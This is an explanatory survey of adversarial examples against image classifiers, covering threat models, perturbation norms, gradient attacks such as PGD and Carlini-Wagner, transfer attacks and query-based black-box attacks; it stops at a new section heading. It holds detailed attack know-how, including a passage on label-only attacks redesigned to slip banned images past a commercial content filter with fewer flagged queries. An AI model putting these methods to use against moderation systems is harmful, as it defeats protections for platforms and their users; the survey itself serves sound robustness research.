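# Adversarial Examples in Deep Networks: Attacks, Explanations, Defences and the Link to Generalisation

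## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. The input is usually a photograph, and a deep neural network that correctly names the object in it may name something unrelated after a change too faint for a person to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks often make these errors with high confidence. Researchers study such inputs partly because attackers could use them and partly because they reveal a difference between how networks and people recognise things.

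A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. Here the input is an image, encoded as a list of pixel values. A neural network computes this function in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the previous layer's output and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the most probable label is the prediction. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the right label falls. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over many labelled images. The gradient of the loss, which lists its rate of change with respect to each weight, gives the direction of each step.

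The same calculus works when the weights stay fixed and the input varies. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker can use this gradient to try to make the network fail, by changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

### From spam filters to photographs

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004 and object to the common habit of starting its history ten years later. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game against a spammer who incurs a penalty for every change to a message. They computed the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that would get a spam message past a naive Bayes filter,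 which adds up a weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that a spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 innocent-looking words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages needed 30.

These filters were linear, and a more flexible classifier might have resisted attack. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) attacked nonlinear support vector machines and small neural networks. The attacker starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient that lowers the classifier's "malicious" score, staying within a maximum distance of the original. The attack easily evaded detectors of malware in PDF files.

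Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the most accurate image networks of the day had the same weakness, and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took an image x and a chosen wrong label l, and looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that made the network label x + r as l. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and searched for the weight that produced label l with the smallest change. They applied this to a random selection of photographs that AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning prominent in computer vision, had classified correctly, and made it label them all as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than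 two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise has a much weaker effect. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, whereas adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes the boundary between two labels as lying far from a typical image in most random directions and very close to it in some particular ones.

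Szegedy and colleagues also found that many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they fool networks other than the one used to make them. They pointed to the puzzle of how networks could generalise well, accurately classifying photographs that were not in their training data, yet misclassify a nearly identical version of almost every one of those photographs.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

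A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what it knows and what it may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, as in the ostrich experiment. (Older security papers use "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users, so Biggio and Roli prefer "error-specific" and "error-generic".) In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that targeted attacks required only modestly larger changes than untargeted ones, and that the gap shrank as image resolution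 rose. Attacks also differ in whether the attacker has the model's weights (white-box) or does not (black-box).

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered and the original input. Its size, measured by a norm, may not exceed the attacker's perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of absolute changes. If an attacker alters one value by 3 and another by 4, the perturbation has size 4 in L-infinity, 5 in L2 and 7 in L1.

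Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 input values. Standard ImageNet has a thousand classes, and an image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual L-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses both in its public ranking of defences, along with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

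These budgets allow different perturbations. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of L2 length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that L2 budget allows a shift of only about 2.3/255 per value, but it also lets an attacker move a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. On ImageNet, shifting every value by 4/255 gives a larger L2 length, about 6.1, because each image has many more values.

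How much damage a given budget permits depends on the dual norm. Take a linear score g(x) = w·x + b with weights w. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε times the L1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation points along w, and the score rises by ε times the L2 norm of w. So L1 is the dual of L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. Over a small enough neighbourhood, a deep network's loss is nearly linear, with the input gradient in place of w. The dual norm of that gradient is then, to a first approximation, the most an attacker can add to the loss per unit of budget.

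The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the predicted label changes. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of g(x) = w·x + b, the margin is |g(x)| divided by the dual norm of w. There is no such formula for a network, but a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the difference between the top two scores has Lipschitz constant L, the margin is at least that difference at x divided by L, because a smaller change to the input could not reduce the difference to zero.

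This floor is only as good as the estimate of L. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers at between 2.75 and 11. The bound for the whole network is the product of these values, close to 800,000, so the guarantee covers only extremely small changes to the input. They noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would rule them out.

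### Three definitions that usually agree

Papers differ on what counts as a successful perturbation, often without mentioning it. Write h(x) for the classifier's label for an image x, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for the perturbed image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish definitions by what they compare with h(x′):

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The output moves, whether or not it was right before.
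- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the original's true label.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output is wrong for the perturbed image itself.

The definitions coincide if we assume that the classifier labels the original correctly and that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, because h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then all the same label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that both assumptions nearly hold for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation budget, so most experimental papers can ignore the differences.

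When the assumptions fail, the definitions can give very different results. A perfect classifier has no error region, so nothing can fool it by that definition. By the other two, it looks vulnerable as soon as the budget is large enough to turn a real 3 into a real 5, because its output then correctly changes. The opposite mistake, overstating robustness, is also possible. Diochnos and colleagues analysed rules that output "yes" only if every feature on a list is present, with inputs in which each feature is present or absent at random. Suppose the true rule lists 4 features and the learned rule lists 100. By their formulas, an attacker must alter about 50 features on average to change the learned rule's output, which suggests great robustness. But making the output wrong takes at most 5 changes on average, because the attacker only needs to add the few features that turn the true answer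 into "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no".

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. Its practical drawback is that nobody has labelled the perturbed images, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. Benchmarks generally compare the model's output on the perturbed image with the original image's label, and assume the perturbation budget is small enough that this label stays correct.

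### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so an input does not count if even one allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. Random testing is a poor way to find such failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

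Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. With a budget of 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of possible perturbed images can have nearly 3,800 digits. Some methods avoid checking every image, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, the computing time needed for a guaranteed answer can grow exponentially.

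Researchers therefore run attacks. An image does not count as robust if an attack finds a perturbation that fools the model, but a failed attack does not prove the image robust, because a better attack might succeed. If an attack fools a model on 4,000 of 10,000 test images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be far lower. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for a given image, that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

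The upper bound can be very loose. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a new attack lowered the bound for one MNIST classifier by more than 22 percentage points compared with many repeated runs of an established attack. Reporting each attack's error rate separately can also overstate robustness. If one attack fools a model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half, each error rate is 50%, although every image can be misclassified. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, proposed taking the worst outcome for each image before averaging, which gives the correct error of 100% here.

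In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 100%, while the best robust accuracy against L-infinity perturbations is barely over 70%. They put the likely ceiling for robust accuracy near 90%, because people also no longer see some perturbed images as matching their labels.

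### What a norm leaves out

The budget is an imperfect substitute for a person's judgement that the picture still looks the same, or at least still shows the same thing. According to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), a slight rotation is almost invisible to people but large in any of these norms, while removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the change is small in the norm.

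Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested directly how well p-norms match human perception. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until they could just tell the picture from the original, and the analysis included only the 42 who passed attention checks. In one comparison, the experimenters altered 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. At equal strength, the two perturbations have the same size in every p-norm. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes at a strength of 37, on a scale where pixel values run to 255, but noticed the scattered change only at 62. No p-norm can reflect this difference, because its value does not depend on where in the picture the changes fall.

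A budget that allows changes of meaning is a more serious problem for measuring robustness. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST classifier certified to have 87% robust accuracy at the large L-infinity budget of 0.4. Within that budget, they altered digits by hand so that people read them as different digits, and the classifier's labels matched theirs on only 12% of these images. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed the wrong behaviour because it required the model to keep the old label even after the digit had changed.

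A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one, one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could classify any image without error by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Carlini and colleagues still defend the simple norms. They accept that robustness within a norm budget does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but argue that a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

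## How an attacker with full access finds a perturbation

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and can therefore treat the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

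minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model giving x + δ a wrong label, and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Fixed-budget attacks suit benchmarks, which report robust accuracy at an agreed ε. Minimum-distance attacks estimate each image's margin. Both optimisation problems are hard for deep networks because the loss has many local maxima and minima as the pixels vary. A method that follows the gradient can stop at any of them, so all practical attacks are approximations.

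### The original search with L-BFGS

The 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues was a minimum-distance attack with a chosen wrong label t. An optimiser cannot use the label itself, which stays the same over small changes in the pixels and then switches abruptly, leaving no gradient to follow. Their weighted sum has a penalty in its place. They minimised

c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

within the valid pixel range. The second term is the loss computed as if t were the correct label, so lowering it raises the probability of t. The constant c is the price of distortion. If c is too large, δ stays near zero and the label does not change. If c is too small, δ grows larger than it needs to be. Each new value of c means solving the whole problem again with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients.

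This procedure would find the smallest perturbation exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). For networks it gives only an approximation, but it succeeded on every network that Szegedy and colleagues tried, including a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights. Its main drawback was that it was slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed it at more than 50 seconds per image against one CIFAR-10 network on a 2015 laptop.

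### One step along the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the search with a single step. It follows from a first-order expansion of the loss. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the best perturbation is the same as for a linear score, with ∇L in place of the weights. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel value separately, so every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

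δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Under an L2 budget the pixels share one allowance, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the best step points along the gradient:

δ = ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

This step puts most of the perturbation into the pixels with the largest gradients, whereas the sign step changes a pixel with a tiny gradient as much as any other. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label t and subtracts the step to lower that loss.

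The method needs only one gradient computation. It is exact for logistic regression because the classifier is linear, so the sign of the input gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a sign step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also tested a deeper network on MNIST, which misclassified 89.4% of images with the same step size, at an average confidence of 97.6%. They took these results as evidence that networks behave almost linearly.

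The approximation fails when the loss surface curves within the budget, because the gradient at x describes the surface only near x. A full step of ε can cross a region where the model misclassifies the image and end where the model classifies it correctly again. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not make the model misclassify every image with this method, even with a very large ε.

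### Many small steps with projection

The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, this means limiting each value to within ε of the original and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. For an L2 budget, the attacker shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer. (The attacker is climbing the loss, so the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.)

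A classifier with three pixels shows one complete update. Suppose it computes the score

g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 4x₃ + 3

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image is x = (0.60, 0.30, 0.98), and its correct label is "cat". Its score is 1.80 − 0.60 − 3.92 + 3 = 0.28, so the classifier is right. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^−g), the probability of "cat" is p = 0.57, and the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights:

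∇L = −0.43 × (3, −2, −4) = (−1.29, 0.86, 1.72)

The signs are (−, +, +). Let the budget be ε = 0.05 and the step size α = 0.08, deliberately larger than the budget so that the projection has an effect.

| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.28 | cat |
| After the sign step | 0.52 | 0.38 | 1.06 | −0.44 | dog, but not allowed |
| Limited to 0.05 from the original | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.03 | −0.17 | dog, but not a valid image |
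| Limited to the range 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.00 | −0.05 | dog |

The final image is within the budget, and the model misclassifies it. The third pixel could move only 0.02 because it was already almost white, and the attack narrowly succeeded. In a deep network, the gradient would be different at the new image, so the attacker would recompute it and take another step.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. A network they had trained to resist attack correctly classified 56.1% of the test images after the single sign step, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps, and 45.8% after 20.

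Taking the sign of the gradient at each step keeps the step size the same however small the gradient is, but it is not strictly necessary. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) compared sign steps with raw-gradient steps in a seven-step attack. The sign version was slightly stronger, leaving 43.2% of images correctly classified compared with 44.65%, but the paper also proposes a modified raw-gradient attack that outperforms the sign version.

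### Why attackers restart from random points

The local maximum that PGD reaches depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues therefore started it from random points within the budget, running it from 100,000 such points for each of five images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find maxima with much higher loss.

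Restarts can still help when runs reach similar losses, because a small difference can decide the label of an image near the boundary. An attack-resistant MNIST network correctly classified 93.2% of images after one 40-step run. Accuracy fell to 90.4% with 20 restarts, counting an image as fooled if any run succeeded, and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

The gain from random starts comes from repeating the attack. In a single seven-step run, *Rethinking PGD Attack* found almost no difference between a random start (43.2%) and starting at the original image (43.27%). *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness, because they explore more of the input space. On newer architectures, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens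 of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports higher success rates with three random starts per image, both for vision transformers and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

PGD runs from uniformly random starts tend to move toward the same local optimum, according to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), so these starts are a crude way to get variety. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) instead chose starting points that spread out the model's outputs. The first such start was sometimes less effective than an ordinary random one, but measured accuracy fell further as the number of restarts grew.

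### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

DeepFool is a minimum-distance attack, so it needs no budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began with the linear two-class case, where the shortest route to the boundary has a formula. The attacker moves straight towards the plane where g(x) = 0:

δ = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of g at the current image, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. This is closely related to Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. With more than two labels, there is one boundary for each wrong label. DeepFool estimates the distance to each by dividing the gap between the two labels' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest. The process can end exactly on the boundary, so the attacker then lengthens the total perturbation by 2%. An L-infinity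 version uses the L1 norm of the gradient difference to estimate distance and the sign of that difference to take the step.

On the three-pixel image, the formula gives δ = (−0.029, 0.019, 0.039), with a length of 0.052. This would raise the third pixel to 1.019, above the maximum of 1. The published algorithm does not prevent this. If the attacker lowers the third pixel to 1, the score is 0.07 and the label is still "cat".

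On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's Euclidean (L2) length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS and 0.18 for the sign method. Measuring size in L2 puts the sign method at a disadvantage, because it is designed for L-infinity and moves every pixel by the full allowed amount.

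DeepFool is a greedy algorithm. At each step it moves towards whichever boundary appears nearest, and it never revisits earlier steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but believed that it came close. A slower attack published the next year found much smaller perturbations.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack and the choice of loss

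Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the penalty approach of Szegedy and colleagues and tested its parts separately. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a function that reaches zero when the model outputs the target label t. They compared seven choices of f and settled on

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

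Z(x′)ᵢ is the score for label i before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The inner difference is the highest score among the other labels minus the score for t. With κ = 0, the penalty disappears once these two scores are equal, and the optimisation then only shrinks δ. With a larger κ, the score for t must exceed the others by at least κ, which produces confident errors.

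Using scores instead of probabilities matters because probabilities are almost flat around a confidently classified image. In the three-pixel example, the loss gradient contained the factor 1 − p, which was 0.43. If the score had been 20, that factor would have been about two billionths. At 200, a 32-bit number would round it to zero, and the gradient's sign would give no direction. Carlini and Wagner found this problem in networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence of the time that made the scores about 100 times larger. They found that L-BFGS stopped without making progress on these networks, but worked again with a loss based on scores.

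Even when the gradient does not vanish completely, a loss based on probabilities makes it hard to choose c. For one such loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the optimiser lowers f quickly without keeping δ small.

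Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy, the standard training loss, the worst of the seven they compared, but three others did worse in their table. With a random target on MNIST, cross-entropy always succeeded, though its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of the chosen f. Three losses built directly on probabilities failed on roughly half of the images. The choice of loss also matters less on some networks than on others. When Mądry and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner loss in PGD against their attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps, slightly higher than the 45.8% after 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

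Carlini and Wagner kept pixels in the valid range by writing each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and optimising over v. They searched for c by bisection, with up to 10,000 optimiser steps for each value tried, and could add random restarts. Their perturbations were so small that rounding pixels to whole brightness levels sometimes undid them, so they repaired the rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time.

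The L-infinity version needed a different penalty because the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. Its gradient reduces only that change while others grow, so the optimiser swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold each time the attack kept all changes below it.

The L2 attack needed an average perturbation of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool, so DeepFool's estimates of the margins were several times too large. The L-infinity attack was compared with the single sign step and with repeated sign steps from the original image. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the target label was random, with the average size of the successful perturbations in brackets.

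| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Repeated sign steps | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.010) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

A single sign step rarely forces a particular label on ImageNet. Repeated sign steps came close to the Carlini–Wagner results in about a tenth of the running time. For the easiest target label on CIFAR-10, they found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner (0.0078 against 0.0092). This helps explain why PGD became the usual choice for fixed L-infinity budgets.

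### What the attacks do to undefended networks

Even the weakest of these attacks sharply reduces an ordinary network's accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 99.2% clean accuracy, and one sign step at a budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Stronger attacks reduce accuracy to zero at the usual benchmark budgets. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, on a WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network with 28 layers. The network had 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

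Larger training sets and newer architectures have not removed the weakness. CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, classifies a picture by finding the label whose text description matches it best. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, tested a version with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. With a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one brightness level, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.13% to 1.48% under 20 steps of PGD and to 0.00% under AutoAttack.

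CLIP kept a little accuracy on some easier tasks at a budget of 1/255. On STL-10, which has ten broad classes, its accuracy fell from 97.17% to 38.50% under 20-step PGD and to 16.23% under AutoAttack. The gap shows how much 20-step PGD can overstate robustness. In a separate evaluation at twice that budget, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for two CLIP vision transformers, both on ImageNet and on average over 13 other classification datasets.

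## Attacks without access to the model and attacks on physical objects

White-box attacks need the model's weights, but companies that offer a classifier over the internet usually keep these secret and return only labels, sometimes with scores. An attacker without the weights can compute a perturbation on a different model and hope it also fools the hidden one, or send the hidden model many slightly different images and learn from the outputs which changes help. Attacks on physical objects are harder in another way, because the attacker controls the object but not the camera.

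### Transfer from a substitute model

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier that MetaMind had trained for them on MNIST and that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind's model label them, and trained a small substitute network on the labelled images. They then made a new image from each old one by moving every pixel 0.1 along the sign of the gradient of the substitute's score for the label MetaMind's model had given the old one. MetaMind's model labelled the new images, and they retrained the substitute on the larger set. After six rounds, the set contained 6,400 images. Random noise images did not work as training data, probably because they look nothing like digits.

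The finished substitute classified only 67% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's model. But when Papernot and colleagues computed single sign steps of size 0.3 on the substitute, MetaMind's model mislabelled 78.72% of the altered images. The figure rose to 84.24% when they started from 150 real MNIST test images. A substitute can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still work, as long as its gradients point in similar directions to the target's. It can also be a different kind of model from the target. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression both worked as substitutes for every type of classifier tested except decision trees.

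MNIST digits are small and simple, and 0.3 is a large budget. For photographs, the most thorough comparison is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026), a review and benchmark covering more than a hundred transfer attacks. In its main tests, the attacker computed perturbations on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and applied them to other networks without sending any queries. The budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each network mislabelled.

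| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Repeated sign steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

Repeated sign steps fool the substitute almost every time but transfer worse than a single step. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe this as overfitting, in which the perturbation exploits details of one network that other networks do not share. Momentum improves transfer by averaging each gradient with earlier ones. OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. Using several substitutes also helps. Running the momentum attack on four convolutional networks at once raised the success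 rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%.

The benchmark also casts doubt on some of the progress that earlier papers reported. Several newer attacks did worse than an older one that was already available for comparison, and some papers had compared their attack only with weaker types of attack. Targeted transfer remains much harder. Against the adversarially trained network, OPS produced the chosen label for 45.2% of images, while no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3%.

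### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the service returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient of the hidden model itself. The obvious method is to change one pixel value at a time and record how the score moves, but for an ImageNet image each gradient would then take more than 150,000 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random noise patterns u₁, …, uₙ instead. They added each pattern to the image, subtracted it from the image, and compared the two scores:

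g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here P is the probability of the target label and σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the probability get a positive weight and patterns that lower it get a negative one, so the sum points roughly along the gradient. The attacker then runs PGD with this estimate. On an ImageNet classifier with a budget of 0.05, the attack made the classifier output a randomly chosen target label for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

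Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries and can work without estimating gradients. The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) is a random search. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering the colour values in each by the full budget. It then picks a random square, shifts its colours to one end of the budget or the other, and keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the others shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. With a budget of 0.05, the attack needed on average between 31 and 197 queries on three ImageNet networks and failed on at most 0.3% of images. Because it uses no gradients, it is also useful for testing defences that only make gradients uninformative, and AutoAttack includes it for white-box evaluation.

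### Searching with labels alone

With only the predicted label, most small changes to an image produce no visible response. The exception is at the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change can switch the answer. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), exploits this in three repeated steps:

1. Start from an image that the model already mislabels, and use binary search along the line to the original to find a point on the boundary.
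2. Add many small random changes at that point. Average them, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and the rest as negative. The average approximates the direction that leads away from the correct label.
3. Take a step in that direction, then return to the boundary by binary search, now closer to the original.

RayS, a label-only attack for L-infinity budgets, skips the direction estimate. It shifts every pixel value up or down by the same amount, flips the direction of the shift in one rectangular block at a time, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary nearer. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared label-only attacks on a ResNet-50. The table lists the medians for these attacks beside those for the score-based attacks. The networks and budgets differ, so only the large differences are informative.

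| What the attacker sees | Attack | Goal and L-infinity budget | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Square Attack | any wrong label, 0.05 | 1 to 24 |
| All scores | Gradient estimate (Ilyas and colleagues) | chosen label, 0.05 | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | Gradient estimate (Ilyas and colleagues) | chosen label, 0.05 | 49,624 |
| Label only | RayS | any wrong label, 8/255 | 328 |
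| Label only | HopSkipJump | any wrong label, 8/255 | 3,591 |
| Label only | Gradient estimate (Ilyas and colleagues) | chosen label, 0.05 | 2.7 million |

These queries usually cost little. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter whose 2018 price was $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, 11,550 queries cost about $22 and 2.7 million cost about $6,500.

Detection may be a greater obstacle than price. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter risks a suspended account every time the filter flags it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that such a filter would flag between 50% and 84% of the queries in existing label-only attacks. They redesigned the attacks to make fewer flagged queries, and used their version of RayS to evade a commercial detector of sexual images. On ImageNet, the original RayS made a median of 244 flagged queries per image.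 The redesign cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 across their tests, which would still leave roughly a hundred per image.

### One perturbation for many images

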